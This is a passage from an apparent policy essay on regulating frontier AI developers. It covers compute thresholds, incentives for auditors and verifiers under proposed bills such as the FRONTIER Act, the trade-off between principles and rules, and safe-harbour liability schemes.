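However, the bill lets the official raise the thresholds but not lower them. If algorithms keep improving at their recent pace, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 1.6 × 10^25 in two years. The official could know that such models were dangerous and still have no power to cover them. The European Commission is better placed because it can designate an individual model below its threshold.

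Updating the threshold, even to a well-chosen level, changes only which developers fall below it. It doesn't give those developers a reason to look for risks, and a regulator that relies on them to report what their models can do may learn too late that the threshold needs to change. Updates work better alongside liability or government testing for models below the threshold.

### Auditors and their own reasons to look

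Outside audits can make up for a developer's weak incentive to assess if the auditor looks for hazards the developer missed. Illinois's audit mainly checks whether a company follows its framework, and the FRONTIER Act's annual audit would do the same. The bill's separate verifier would be more useful for finding omissions because it would judge the framework itself.

The verifier also needs to face a penalty for bad verification. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But people could sue it over a catastrophe only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, perhaps few organisations would accept the work, because one such lawsuit could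 ruin them.

Losing a licence is a credible threat only if someone discovers the verifier's mistakes. A careless verifier could keep its licence for years because the catastrophes that would expose its mistakes are rare. The bill partly addresses this by letting the government order extra assessments to reproduce a verifier's findings. If officials did this at random, verifiers would have a reason to be thorough even when an accident was unlikely.

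There may also be too few organisations qualified to do outside checks at first. ARI argues that there is no independent private market for this work yet, so the government should start by doing it and gradually hand it over to private organisations. Developers would still need to do their own assessments, since they see a model months before anyone else. They also shouldn't repeat the ministry's mistake with the Nimrod, when it treated an outside check as a reason to stop thinking about the danger.

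### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles and making them more specific as knowledge improves. A principle might require frontier AI systems to be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol. Some requirements could be rules from the start. Regulators and outside experts would closely monitor how developers applied the principles, and governments would urgently build their own expertise.

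Schuett and colleagues base their recommendation on the assumptions that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, and that developers are best placed to invent safety practices even though their interests differ from the public's. They also assume that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules, and that developers can cope with legal uncertainty. They accept that more rules might be better where these assumptions are wrong.

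As of 2026, the assumptions fit some hazards better than others. Leading developers already test whether their models can help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a regulator could require minimum tests for both. Loss of control is less well understood, and OpenAI still calls most of its danger levels for that hazard exploratory. A detailed rule on loss of control could therefore lock an immature test into law. Schuett and colleagues allow for this difference, since they expect the right amount of detail to vary between requirements.

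Principles also need close supervision, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex and OpenAI's ambiguous framework showed. If a government adopts principles but never hires people who can challenge a company's interpretation of them, its regulation will be close to voluntary.

Legislators would also have to decide whether a rule replaces the existing principle or applies alongside it. If the rule replaces the principle, a developer that passes the prescribed test has no further duty, even if it has learned that the test misses something. Keeping both in force would match the arrangement in American workplace safety law. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this for the largest developers, because regulators would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year, while verifiers would still apply the broader test of adequacy.

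### The cost of an open duty

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that principles give developers less certainty and cost more to enforce. A regulator can check in an afternoon whether a company has run a named test, but may need weeks and several specialists to decide whether its whole approach was adequate. A verifier comparing a model's expected benefits with its catastrophic risk must estimate both, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

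An open-ended duty to assess risk can also lead companies to produce paperwork instead of looking for dangers, as BAE did for the Nimrod aircraft. A verifier who runs some tests independently is harder to satisfy with paperwork than one who only reads reports.

Legislators can reduce the uncertainty by clearly requiring developers to assess risk while leaving the content of the assessment partly open. A developer would know that it must look for ways its model could cause mass harm, record what it tried and explain its conclusions. It could still be unsure whether a court would find the search adequate, but it could not reasonably think that doing nothing was enough.

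Fryc describes bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would make assessment a condition of a safe harbour. Developers would be protected from product liability claims if they tested their systems according to industry best practice and gave the state attorney general a data sheet listing the foreseeable risks they had found, the steps they had taken and the results of adversarial testing. This is more predictable than a bare duty of care, and developers would have to do at least some testing to complete the data sheet. But if the protection is complete, a developer has little legal reason to keep testing once its list of risks looks adequate. A rebuttable presumption would preserve more of the incentive, especially if a claimant could defeat it by showing that the developer had skipped an obvious test.

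Costs matter more for small developers. A company spending $10 billion on AI over three years can afford a verifier and a team of lawyers, while a start-up might abandon a useful model because it can't predict what a court would expect. A law could give small developers a short list of inexpensive tests and require further work only if the results are worrying, so that they know where to begin. They would still have to answer for a danger they discovered outside the list, as General Dynamics did.
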